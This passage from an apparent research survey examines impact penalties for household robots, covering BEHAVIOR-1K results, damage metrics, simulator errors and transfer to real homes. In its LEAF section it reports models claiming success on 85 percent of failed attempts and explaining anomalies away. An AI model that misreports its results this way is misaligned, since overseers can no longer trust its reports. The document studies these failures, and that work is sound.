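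In household simulators, researchers have preferred to measure damage directly. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds a "health" value to each object in BEHAVIOR-1K and in RoboCasa, another kitchen simulator. The program lowers this value according to contact forces, temperature and exposure to liquid, so it can register a cracked vase that never moved. Most of the tasks can be completed in an easy way that risks damage or in a safer way that takes more care, the same choice the agent faced with the vase in the grid worlds. A researcher could train a robot there with AUP or an approximate version of relative reachability, hide the health values from it, and use them as the test score, as Wainwright and Eckersley did with the green cells.

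## Do robots disturb homes for lack of skill or lack of incentive?

An impact penalty changes which behaviour earns the most points, so it helps only a robot that is capable of behaving better. A robot delivering a box might earn 10 points by a short route that breaks a vase and 8 points by a detour. A 5-point penalty for breaking the vase lowers the short route's score to 5, so a robot that has good control of its arm and lacked only an incentive switches to the detour.

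Suppose instead that the robot is clumsy and its arm breaks the vase on 40 percent of detours. With the 5-point penalty, the detour is worth 8 − 0.4 × 5 = 6 points, so the robot takes it and keeps breaking vases. If the designer raises the penalty to 25 points, the detour is worth −2 points and the short route −15, so the robot does best by staying put. A researcher who counted only broken vases would conclude that the penalty works, although the robot no longer delivers anything.

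Skill and incentive are linked during training, because penalizing a robot for every bump can also teach it to steer better. This may account for some of the improvement in Ni and colleagues' kitchens. Researchers can still distinguish the two causes by holding the amount of training fixed and testing the robot's skill separately.

### A robot that does nothing looks careful

The CollectTrash results in *BEHAVIOR-1K* show that a measure of disturbance can easily reward failure. The last column of the table divides the average displacement by the success rate.

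| Robot | Success | Average displacement | Metres per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never completed the task | 0% | 0.00 m | none completed |
| Current view only | 42% | 12.34 m | 29 |
| Current view and last three observations | 63% | 10.82 m | 17 |

The robot that collected no trash ranks best if displacement is the only measure, at 0.00 metres. A penalty strong enough to make a robot stop moving would produce the same figure.

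Rasouli and colleagues reran the two best policies of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge on 20 tasks. They counted a violation when a robot dropped or mishandled an object, or moved a supporting object such as a chopping board by more than 10 centimetres. Many attempts failed because the robot couldn't grasp something or reach the right position. They point out that in those cases the task doesn't progress and there is little chance of a violation.

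A robot can also disturb a room while failing its task. When the 2025 winner tried to cook cabbage, it met none of the goals but averaged 1.5 violations involving supporting objects. When cooking bacon, the runner-up averaged 4.8 violations involving the task's own objects, with a Q-score of 0.06, while the winner averaged 0.3, with a Q-score of 0.41. A very weak robot may touch nothing, and a slightly better one may pick things up and drop them. Comparing how much two robots of different ability disturb a home therefore reveals little about their incentives.

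There is also direct evidence that many of these accidents come from a lack of skill. Both policies learned by imitating people, and Rasouli and colleagues found that violations were rare in the demonstrations but frequent when the robots acted on their own. Training had already encouraged the robots to move as carefully as the demonstrators, but they did not copy them well enough. A penalty might still help by giving more weight to the copying errors that do harm, so that a hand two centimetres off course is penalized more next to a glass than in mid-air.

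Eight robotics experts also watched all 500 of the winner's recorded attempts at the challenge's 50 tasks. The most common error was a failed grasp, but collisions were common too. Almost all the collisions were with something the robot wasn't handling at the time, such as furniture or a container, although the rooms were mostly uncluttered. An impact penalty is meant to discourage this kind of contact. The recordings can't show whether the robot could have steered around these things, because nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so beyond matching the demonstrations.

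### How quickly skill has risen

In 2025, robots failed at BEHAVIOR's chores so often that testing incentives would have been nearly useless. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists a Q-score of 0.26 on the held-out test for the winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, which fully succeeded in 12.4 percent of attempts. Four of the 18 entries scored zero.

The best entries of 2026 did far better. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes IF1001, which placed second, and lists the final top six on the private test.

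| Team | Place | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 1st in 2025 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| The North Star | 1st in 2026 | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 2nd in 2026 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 3rd in 2026 | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 4th in 2026 | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | 5th in 2026 | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 6th in 2026 | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The 2026 test also reduced the time limit from twice the average human time to 1.5 times. On the 50 tasks common to both years, He and colleagues' system completed 38.1 percent of its attempts on the public test layouts, compared with 11.2 percent for the 2025 winner. Their system is a world action model, which predicts the next few video frames together with the robot's movements.

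*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* describes how Robot Learning Collective, which came ninth in 2026, gave 14 tasks to an agent that was built on GPT-6 Astra and controlled the robot by writing short programs. The agent first practised each task on training layouts, where it could save a scene, try one part of the chore, check which goal conditions held and try again. The team then froze the agent's notes and conversation for the test. The agent's average Q-score across the 14 tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's learned policy.

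The team chose these tasks because the agent had done better on them in trials or because the learned policy scored about zero, so the gap between the two is larger than it would be on typical chores. The agent was also slow and expensive, with a typical episode taking 38 minutes and costing tens of dollars. Even so, it makes it possible to test incentives on some chores that were unusable for this before. On installing smoke detectors, for example, the agent scored 1.0 and the learned policy scored 0.10.

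Most remaining failures look like failures of skill. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a robot that succeeded at 80 percent of single actions in a simulated kitchen. On tasks that combined these actions and required moving between work areas, it succeeded in only 19 percent of attempts. If every step succeeded independently 80 percent of the time, a seven-step chore would succeed about 21 percent of the time, so small weaknesses are enough to explain a drop this large. Of the 81 failures, 53.1 percent came from handling objects, 25.9 percent from moving to a poor position and 21.0 percent from planning.

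Wang and colleagues raised the success rate from 19 to 47 percent without retraining the policy that controlled the robot's movements. They added worked examples, a visual memory and routines for correcting the position of the base and the hand. One routine plans a path that stays 10 centimetres away from visible obstacles. A robot following this path should bump into less furniture, even though it is not penalised for doing so.

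### Accidents that the task already discourages

Some disturbances prevent the robot from finishing its chore, so the ordinary task score already discourages them. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* compares failures on ten tasks in both years, counting an episode with several causes partly towards each. Falls, usually from stumbling over an object, dropped from 7.2 to 4.5 episodes. The researchers think simpler torso control contributed. Dexterity failures stayed at about 30 episodes.

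A robot that trips over a stool loses the rest of its points, but one that kicks the stool aside and keeps walking loses nothing. As robots get better at their tasks, accidents that interrupt the task should become rarer even without an impact penalty, and disturbances that don't interrupt it should make up more of what remains. Similarly, in SafeLife, agents trained without a penalty stopped getting safer after the first part of training. Nobody has reported how safety changes over training in BEHAVIOR.

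The challenge also gives teams an incentive to make their robots hurry. Teams lose points for chores left unfinished when time runs out, but not for a lamp left on the floor. He et al. normally run 26 movement commands in the time allotted for 20. With a method that plans the fastest path within the robot's speed limits, their robot took an average of 211 seconds on chores that took people 313. Robot Learning Collective's learned policy runs 26 commands in the time allotted for 13.

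These choices are reasonable under the rules, but they might cause more collisions. A researcher could test this without training anything by running one policy at several speeds and recording what it moves on the tasks it completes. If the robot moves less furniture at slower speeds and completes as many tasks, it already had the skill to avoid the disturbance, and the scoring gave its designers no reason to use it.

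### Chores that robots can already do

A penalty is easiest to test on a chore that the robot completes almost every time. A policy that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so a drop from one success to none could easily be chance. If the policy normally succeeds every time, a penalty that makes it freeze is obvious within a few attempts. Disturbance is also easier to interpret, because nearly every attempt includes the whole chore and the same opportunities for an accident.

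Several BEHAVIOR chores now come close. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes A²-MEAS, the system behind the fourth-placed entry. One model controls the robot while another detects failures and suggests corrections. The system completed 11 of the 100 tasks in all 10 public trials. The table lists these tasks and storing honey, which He and colleagues solved every time. They ran each task's ten public layouts three times.

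| Task | A²-MEAS | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 |
| Storing honey | 9 of 10 | 30 of 30 |
| Making microwave popcorn | 10 of 10 | 29 of 30 |
| Moving boxes to storage | 10 of 10 | 28 of 30 |
| Cooking hot dogs | 10 of 10 | 26 of 30 |
| Composting waste | 10 of 10 | 26 of 30 |
| Laying tile floors | 10 of 10 | 25 of 30 |
| Storing batteries | 10 of 10 | 24 of 30 |
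| Turning on a radio | 10 of 10 | 20 of 30 |
| Putting dirty dishes in the sink | 10 of 10 | 16 of 30 |
| Installing a modem | 10 of 10 | 15 of 30 |
| Installing smoke detectors | 10 of 10 | 2 of 30 |

Picking up trash involves three soda cans, and both systems completed the chore in every trial. The robot passes a lot of furniture on its way to the bin.

Ten successes in ten trials can overstate a robot's skill. A robot that succeeds 74 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of ten successes in a row, and with 100 tasks, some perfect scores will be lucky. The A²-MEAS results also come from records selected from several batches of evaluations. Its overall success rate was 32.05 percent on the official hidden test, down from 45.40 percent, partly because a memory limit forced the team to replace the supervising model with a much smaller one. The smoke detector results show that no chore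 is solved for robots in general, so each test of a penalty has to use chores that the policy in that test can do.

The chore must also involve something the robot could disturb. A robot that only presses a button on a radio may have no shortcut that causes damage, in which case a penalty would not change its behavior. A researcher could place a vase on the quickest route to the kitchen, but would have to check that a safe route exists and that the robot still bins the cans with the vase in view. *OopsieVerse* already offers many tasks that can be done by either an easy, risky method or a careful one.

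### When the instruction says what must stay in place

Another way to measure skill is to tell the robot exactly what it must not disturb. If it tries to comply and fails, a stronger incentive is unlikely to help. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that comes close to this, although it was designed to test whether robots learn from their own failures.

LEAF has 40 tasks for a simulated arm at a table, each with a hidden trap that makes the obvious approach fail. Xie and colleagues checked every layout with two scripted robots. One script accounted for the trap and completed the task, which proves that a solution exists. The other didn't account for the trap and was caught by it. A test of an impact penalty needs the same two checks, one showing that the robot can complete the task without breaking a vase, for example, and one showing that another route gives it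 an incentive to break the vase.

Ten of the tasks require the robot to deal with a disturbed scene. In one, lifting a bottle of ketchup knocks a neighbouring box off the tray, and the instruction includes the sentence "Everything else must stay on the tray." In another, the robot can reach some butter only by turning a turntable, an instrumental side effect that a household would want undone, and it has to turn the turntable back to its original angle afterwards. A third includes a warning not to move a tall glass bottle. In some of the ten, the robot drops an object it was carrying or spoils its own earlier work, rather than disturbing uninvolved objects.

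General-purpose models controlled the arm using camera images and simple movement commands. The table gives their first-attempt success rates, counting runs in which the model made a mistake and repaired it.

| Model | Ten tasks with disturbed scenes | All 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.0% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36.7% | 26.7% |
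| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 7.5% |

All six models received the same instructions, so the range from 0 to 70 percent mostly reflects differences in ability. Telling the two weakest models what must stay in place did not help them. By contrast, stating the safety goals in IS-Bench doubled GPT-4o's rate of safe success, but IS-Bench supplies ready-made skills, while LEAF makes the model control the arm.

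### Noticing the damage

Ability here includes identifying the problem as well as moving precisely. After failed first attempts at eight tasks about hidden shapes and physical properties, Xie and colleagues started new copies of each model with different amounts of information. When told only that the earlier attempt had failed, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 43 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 29 percent. When also told the hidden cause, they succeeded 93 and 71 percent of the time, so both could usually carry out a solution once they had that explanation. None of the eight tasks was among the ten with disturbed scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how much an explanation would help a robot that has knocked something over.

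Evidence on this question comes from the 13 tasks in which the program recorded intermediate goals. GPT-6 Astra undid one of its own completed steps in about half of its attempts, for instance by knocking a block off its mark while closing a lid. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 36 percent. Depending on the model, the robot restored everything it had undone in only 10 to 32 percent of the attempts in which this happened. The logs show that once a model had marked a step in its plan as done, it seldom looked at that part of the table again.

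The models were also sometimes wrong about whether they had finished. On two tasks with misleading visual cues, they claimed success in 85 percent of their failed attempts. In one task, a nearly invisible lid covers a box, so cubes dropped over the box land on the lid. Claude Opus 5.5 detected that its arm had stopped too early, but mistook the lid for the bottom of the box and reported that the cubes were in place. In 69 percent of the false claims by Opus and GPT-6 Astra, the model had noticed something odd and explained it away.

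Changes the robot doesn't notice are a problem for any safeguard that relies on its own judgement. A robot that asks its owner before making a large change won't ask about one it hasn't noticed. A training penalty based on the simulator's object positions would still include the change.

Xie and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol a short set of written rules telling it to recheck every completed step after each new one and to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements. With these rules, it restored 60 percent of the steps that had come undone, up from 25 percent, and its false claims of success fell from 22 to 14 percent. Its control of the arm had not changed, so it had already been able to repair more of the damage than it did. A training penalty might teach a similar habit, as one seems to have done when Ni and colleagues' robots learned to look down before moving.

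### The same robot with and without a penalty

An impact penalty is supposed to protect things that nobody named, but LEAF tests only whether a robot can protect things that somebody has named. The ketchup task could test the penalty if the sentence about the tray were deleted. One group of agents would receive the shortened instruction. Another would receive it with a general rule, such as losing a point for each object that ends up out of place. A third would receive the original instruction, to show how well the model does when it knows exactly what matters.

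The same design works for a robot that learns from reward. A researcher would take one policy and a chore it already completes nearly every time, then make three copies and train each for the same number of additional steps. The first copy continues with the task reward alone, the second also receives the impact penalty, and the third is trained directly on the hidden damage score. If $D_{\text{task}}$, $D_{\text{penalty}}$ and $D_{\text{score}}$ are the damage rates of the three copies, the share of avoidable damage that the penalty prevents is

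$$\frac{D_{\text{task}}-D_{\text{penalty}}}{D_{\text{task}}-D_{\text{score}}}$$

Suppose the first copy knocks over the lamp in 30 of 100 soda-can runs, the second in 12 and the third in 10. The robot could have avoided 20 of the 30 accidents, and the penalty prevented 18 of those 20, or 90 percent. If the third copy had instead knocked over the lamp in 28 runs, almost all the accidents would be due to a lack of skill, and even a perfect penalty could prevent only two. Training might also have missed a better solution, so the third copy's result is only an estimate of the lowest damage rate the robot could achieve.

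The penalty could make the second copy abandon the hardest layouts, which would lower its damage rate for the wrong reason. The researcher should report each copy's success rate and compare damage only on layouts that all three complete. He et al. compared speed this way, using 260 task layouts that their robot completed with both methods.

Each copy also needs several runs per layout, because the same system can score differently from run to run. The system built by He and colleagues brought water successfully in 5 of 10 trials in one round and 9 of 10 in each of the next two, though nothing was changed between rounds. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the 2025 winner with its published settings, its scores on three tasks differed from the official ones by more than 27 percent. Running the first copy twice would show how large a difference can arise without any penalty.

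Robot Learning Collective ran about 9,000 evaluation episodes for the 2026 challenge, and its recordings store the positions of all objects, including those the task doesn't mention. A researcher could start by using the successful episodes to measure how much the learned policy moves those other objects on the chores it does well. If it hardly disturbs anything on a particular chore, a penalty has nothing to correct there, and the experiment needs a different chore.

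## Do results in simulated homes hold in real clutter?

Suppose a researcher runs the experiment with three copies of a robot in BEHAVIOR, and the penalty prevents 90 percent of the avoidable accidents with the lamp. Whether it would also protect a real lamp in a crowded living room depends on which accidents the simulator can produce and record, and on how a robot trained there behaves with a real body among real objects and people.

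### What can go wrong in a simulated home

*BEHAVIOR-1K* compares its simulator, OmniGibson, with benchmarks that run in other simulators. The table condenses that comparison and adds a row on breakage.

| Change in the home | OmniGibson | AI2-THOR benchmarks | Habitat 2.0 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects move | yes | yes | yes |
| Liquids flow | yes | no | no |
| Cloth folds | yes | no | no |
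| Temperature and wetness vary by degree | yes | no | no |
| Steam and fire appear | yes | no | no |
| Objects break | with *OopsieVerse* added | yes or no, in Visual Room Rearrangement | not in *ManiSkill-HAB*, its faster version |

*BEHAVIOR-1K* estimates that Habitat 2.0 could support only 23 percent of the 1,000 activities in the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark. More than half of the activities need liquids, cloth or other soft objects. Habitat 3.0 added simulated people, but they wouldn't raise the figure, because none of the 1,000 activities requires a person.

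OmniGibson covers more, often with simple rules. An object warms up when it is next to a heat source that is switched on, and dough turns into a pie once it is hot enough in an oven. The simulator produces such rule-based damage only if someone has written a rule for it. The programming reference that accompanies BEHAVIOR's *Objects* documentation page lists object states such as burnt, frozen, on fire, saturated and covered, but none with a name like "broken" or "scratched". A programmer could have implemented breakage elsewhere, but a wine glass dropped in the standard simulator probably stays intact.

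*OopsieVerse* fills much of this gap. It calculates mechanical damage from impact, compression and tension in both of its simulators. It calculates damage from heat and liquids only in OmniGibson, because the other simulator doesn't supply temperatures or fluids. None of these types of damage covers a floor scratched by a dragged chair. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeVLA-Bench* that someone has to set the damage parameters for each object by hand.

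The gaps between simulated and real homes can change which penalty looks best. In a home full of rigid, unbreakable objects, nearly every side effect is a change of position, which a displacement penalty penalizes and undiscounted relative reachability mostly does not. If a vase cracks where it stands, relative reachability penalizes the damage and a displacement penalty does not. Comparing the two in Habitat 2.0 would test them only on the kind of side effect that a displacement penalty detects better.

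### Damage that a final check misses

A score like BEHAVIOR's Q-score doesn't count effects on objects outside the goal or events that are over by the end of the episode. To measure how much such scores miss, Fan and colleagues added eight checks to two existing benchmarks, LIBERO (tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks), without changing the tasks or the robots' policies. A run fails a check if, for example, an uninvolved object moves more than 5 millimetres, a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees, or a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms. A check doesn't apply when the task requires violating it, such as tilting a bottle to slide it into a wine rack.

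Each of the nine policies tested in the kitchens failed at least one safety check in 38 to 56 percent of its successful runs. The policy with the highest success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9 percent of its runs but came sixth on safety. A run can fail a check without anything breaking. Nudging a jar by 6 millimetres makes a run unsafe here, although it would pass the one-centimetre limit in Li and colleagues' RoboPRO.

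The checks also differ in how long their evidence lasts. In runs that exceeded a force limit, the force typically stayed above it for one control step at the table and four in the kitchen, at most a fifth of a second. Displaced and tilted objects usually stayed that way for dozens of steps. Checking every object at the end of a run would therefore catch most of the displaced jars but miss a hard blow to a cupboard that didn't move. A penalty that compares only the first and last states of the home would also miss the blow.

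Some tasks already specify how more of the room should look. In AI2-THOR's *Rearrangement Challenge 2022* (2022), the agent first sees a room in its ideal state. The program then changes one to five objects, and the agent has to restore the original arrangement. This kind of goal suits tidying up, but few chores specify how the whole room should look afterwards.

Part of the hidden damage may be unavoidable. On 26 of 58 tasks, even the policy with the lowest rate failed a check in some of its successful runs. When the task was to take an object from a drawer and put it on the counter, every successful run of every policy failed a check. Fan and colleagues leave open whether such tasks require the contact or the checks are too strict.

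On other tasks, further training made the robot safer. A π0.5 model that succeeded in 99.5 percent of runs on one set of tabletop tasks was trained further on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe. The share of safe runs rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent on average, while success fell slightly to 98.7 percent. The robot already had the skill to avoid some of these violations, but its original training gave it no incentive to. But the improvement came from training directly on the safety checks, so it doesn't show that a general impact penalty would achieve as much.

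### A crushed cereal box

A physical robot has produced the same kind of false success. In *The Robot Household Marathon Experiment*, Kazhoyan, Stelter and colleagues (2020) had a two-armed PR2 robot set and clear a breakfast table five times, at about 90 minutes a run. In one run, the robot put the cereal box back in its tall drawer, the box fell on its side, and the closing drawer crushed it. The robot still counted the run as successful because it had detected no unrecoverable failure.

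The robot also knocked things over and sometimes bumped into open doors and drawers. Kazhoyan and colleagues blame errors in its estimate of its own position and arms that didn't follow the planned path exactly. The robot couldn't detect when it had accidentally moved a door or drawer, so nobody knows how often this happened.

Before each action, the robot tried movements in a fast simulator until it found one that worked, so these accidents happened during movements that had presumably succeeded in simulation. Five runs on a robot of that generation can't establish a damage rate for today's robots, but they show how an accident can be missing from both the plan and the score.

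Small position errors are a particular problem for impact penalties. A penalty on displacement is zero until the robot touches something, so training in a precise simulator doesn't encourage the robot to leave more room than it needs there. If it learns to pass a vase with 2 centimetres to spare, and its real position varies around the intended one with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, it will hit the vase on about a quarter of its trips. With a margin of 6 centimetres, it would hit the vase on about 2 percent. Adding position errors to the simulator during training would make the penalty favour the larger margin.

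### How hard a robot may push

Some benchmarks limit contact forces, which can catch blows that a final check misses. The limits vary enormously.

| Benchmark | Limit at one moment | Accumulated limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Habitat's *Habitat Rearrangement Challenge 2022* (2022) | 10,000 N | 100,000 N |
| *ManiSkill-HAB*, picking up | none | 5,000 N |
| *ManiSkill-HAB*, placing | none | 7,500 N |
| *ManiSkill-HAB*, opening and closing | none | 10,000 N |
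| Fan and colleagues | 200 N | none |

The Habitat challenge's force limit of 10,000 newtons is about the weight of a metric ton, so it excludes only crashes that would wreck a real kitchen. The original Habitat benchmark had no limit for opening and closing doors and drawers, and *ManiSkill-HAB* added one. The paper also tested picking and placing with an accumulated limit of 1,400 newtons, based on industrial safety standards. Success dropped by 5 to 20 percent, depending on the task.

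Accumulated force is an odd measure of damage. The robots in *ManiSkill-HAB* act 20 times a second for up to 200 steps. If the program adds one reading per step, a robot that leans on a counter with 26 newtons for the full ten seconds exceeds the force limit for picking up an object, even though the push would not harm the counter. A single blow of 4,900 newtons would stay within the limit, though it would shatter a glass.

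These limits also create a different incentive from an impact penalty. The robot fails the whole task if it exceeds the limit, but force below the limit has no effect on the result. So a robot that has used half of its allowance has no incentive to be gentle with the next cupboard.

### From a simulated apartment to a real one

*BEHAVIOR-1K*, which appeared in a preliminary version in 2022 and in full in March 2024, reports the most direct test of whether BEHAVIOR results transfer to the real world. The researchers scanned a mock apartment to create a simulated scene, then had a two-armed Tiago robot collect trash in the physical apartment using the same kinds of ready-made actions as in simulation.

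| Where | Who chose the actions | Runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apartment | trained policy | 50 | about 40% |
| Real apartment | a person | 27 | about 22% |
| Real apartment | trained policy | 26 | 0% |

When a person chose the actions, the robot's remaining problems were mainly in carrying them out and detecting objects. Grasping caused around 40 percent of the real robot's failures, whoever chose the actions. Wrong choices of action caused 44 percent of the trained policy's failures, because real images differed from simulated ones in details such as wood grain and reflections on tables. Small driving errors also left the robot badly positioned to grasp objects. The simulator had no such errors because it assumed the robot always knew where it was.

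Grasping looked easy in simulation because the simulator attached an object to the hand once all the fingers touched it. When the researchers switched to fully physical grasping for the evaluation, success fell to zero on all three chores tested. Making the robot move along its whole path, instead of jumping to the end, reduced success much less, from 42 to 36 percent in trash collection and by 2 and 4 percentage points in the other two chores.

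That small drop is in task success. Comparing impact penalties still requires simulating the arm's full motion, because an arm that jumps to its destination can't knock anything over on the way.

Policies can fail to transfer even between simulated apartments. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, a robot closed the fridge in 87 percent of attempts in the layouts used for training, but never in a new layout where the open door stood against a wall and the arm couldn't reach the handle. The paper does not claim that its robots would work in reality.

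Robots have since done much better in real homes, though not by transfer from simulation. In *BEHAVIOR Robot Suite*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot on demonstrations people gave by steering it. Across five chores, including cleaning a toilet and taking out the trash, it succeeded in an average of 58 percent of attempts in unmodified homes.

They also counted violations, meaning collisions and cases in which a motor lost power from excessive force. Over 75 runs for each method, their own policy had 1 violation. A second policy had 29 and a third had 10, although the third completed even fewer chores than the second. The robot and chores were the same for all three, so the number of violations depended heavily on the policy.

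### When the simulator causes the accident

A simulator can also produce damage that the robot didn't cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that put a can in a basket and let go. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second within one 4-millisecond physics step, and the can flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall by about two centimetres, and it removed the overlap all at once.

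On five tasks that involve such containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included an error of this kind. A fixed threshold in PhysX 5.3.1 caused the false contacts, and the smaller threshold in version 5.4.0 removed them. To compare engines, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, with no robot present. PhysX with the benchmark's settings threw the can out of place in 91 percent of the positions, by a median of 1.55 metres. MuJoCo, another widely used engine, did so in 5 percent.

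BEHAVIOR's kinematic disarrangement would attribute those 1.55 metres to the robot. At the 15 points per metre that Ni and colleagues used, a robot would lose about 23 points for putting the can where it belonged, and could learn to avoid baskets. Unlike the small random differences between repeated runs, an error that recurs in the same situation doesn't average out.

OmniGibson also uses PhysX 5, but Zhou and colleagues didn't audit it. Whether it has this fault depends on its exact version and the shapes of its objects. If it does, the fault could well appear in the soda-can chore, where the robot drops cans into a bin. Both systems compared in the previous section completed that chore in every trial, so the fault can't often determine the outcome. Researchers should still check for sudden jumps in speed before training a robot with a displacement penalty.

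### A person who moves things

*BEHAVIOR-1K* leaves people out because simulating their behaviour and appearance realistically is very hard, so its homes can't test for interference. *Tripwire*, a benchmark from November 2026 (Chen, Zong and colleagues), adds a simulated person to 168 kitchen scenes from RoboCasa365. The person may block the robot's path, move the plate it is about to pick up, close the fridge it has just opened, or chop vegetables next to it. The robot succeeds only if it finishes its task without touching the person.

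Chen and colleagues compared a policy alone with the same policy controlled by a language-model agent. One version of the agent checked the scene only between commands, while the other wrote a small "tripwire" program that continuously monitored the scene and stopped the robot when, for example, somebody came close. They ran a similar comparison on a real arm that hung up a mug or a towel.

| Control | Simulated, alone | Simulated, with person | Real, alone | Real, with person |
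|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 61.9% | 20.8% | 12 of 20 | 1 of 40 |
| Agent checks between commands | 73.8% | 31.0% | 12 of 20 | 5 of 40 |
| Agent with tripwire | 73.2% | 38.7% | 13 of 20 | 25 of 40 |

The simulated columns show results for the strongest of the four policies tested. It scored 61.9 percent in ordinary benchmark runs, where nobody interfered with it, but that score did not indicate that it would touch the person in about half of all episodes.

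These scenes contain what is needed to test for interference, but the score does not measure it. A robot that switches off a burner the person has just lit loses no points if its own task still succeeds. To measure interference, a researcher would have to record which of the person's changes the robot reversed and whether its task required each reversal.

The person's timing would also distort an inaction baseline. The simulated person acts when the robot reaches a certain point, such as grasping an object or opening a door to a certain angle. If the robot stands still, the person never acts. Compared with a run where the robot is idle, everything the person does would count as the robot's impact, including putting plates on the dining table that the robot had cleared of newspapers. To test impact penalties, a researcher would need to make the simulated person act at set times, or at least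 let the person act in the idle run too.

The simulated person has no solid body, so the program detects contact from the geometry, and a collision doesn't push the person over. In the real trials, the person was always one of the researchers, who knew what the robot was supposed to do. A child or a dog would be less predictable in both settings.

### Ranking penalties and predicting damage

A simulator might correctly identify the better of two penalties even if it gets the amount of damage wrong. Both robots would face the same simulated physics, and an error that adds ten accidents to each total doesn't change their order. Some evidence suggests that robots keep their ranking despite such errors. When Fan and colleagues varied their thresholds between half and two and a half times the original values, roughly 92 percent of pairs of policies kept their order on average. After Zhou and colleagues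 repaired the physics engine, the order of five models in simulation followed their order on a real robot. In Chen and colleagues' trials with a person present, the three kinds of control also ranked in the same order in simulation and reality, although the policies, robots and tasks differed.

The last two results concern success, however, and none of these comparisons involves impact penalties. A simulator error can affect one penalty more than another. Leaving out breakage favours a penalty on displacement, as in the home full of unbreakable objects. A penalty that leads the robot to pass close to objects will lose more of its benefit once the robot's position is uncertain. A ranking of penalties is more believable if it stays the same when the researcher adds breakage and position errors and changes the physics engine.

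Predicting how much a robot will damage in a real home is much harder. For the same can in the same basket, one physics engine gave a figure of 91 percent and the other gave 5 percent. Fan and colleagues warn that simulated contact forces may be inaccurate because MuJoCo smooths out brief impacts. In their pilot with a real arm, 4 of 26 successful runs (15 percent) were unsafe, compared with 22 percent of successful runs in simulation. The similarity of these rates is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because the pilot applied only two of the eight kinds of check, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 34 percent.

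Predictions made in simulation are also hard to check against real outcomes. *Failing Gracefully*, an anonymous manuscript about robot failures in homes, reports that real-world data on the consequences of these failures is scarce. It proposes a simulator that makes joints go limp or sensors fail, and uses the resulting contact forces as a stand-in for damage. Its planner adds a penalty for the harm that would result if the robot failed at that moment, multiplying the probability of harm to each nearby person or object by its severity. A robot carrying hot water would then keep the bottle away from people even if it never predicted a drop. Ordinary impact penalties give no reason for this caution when the simulated robot never breaks down.

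A real-world comparison of two robots needn't be very large. In the soda-can example, the penalty lowered the share of runs with a fallen lamp from 30 to 12 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of that size, a researcher would need about 80 real runs with each robot, three times as many as in either part of the real-apartment trial. At three minutes a run, testing both robots would take eight hours, plus the time to put the cans and the lamp back.
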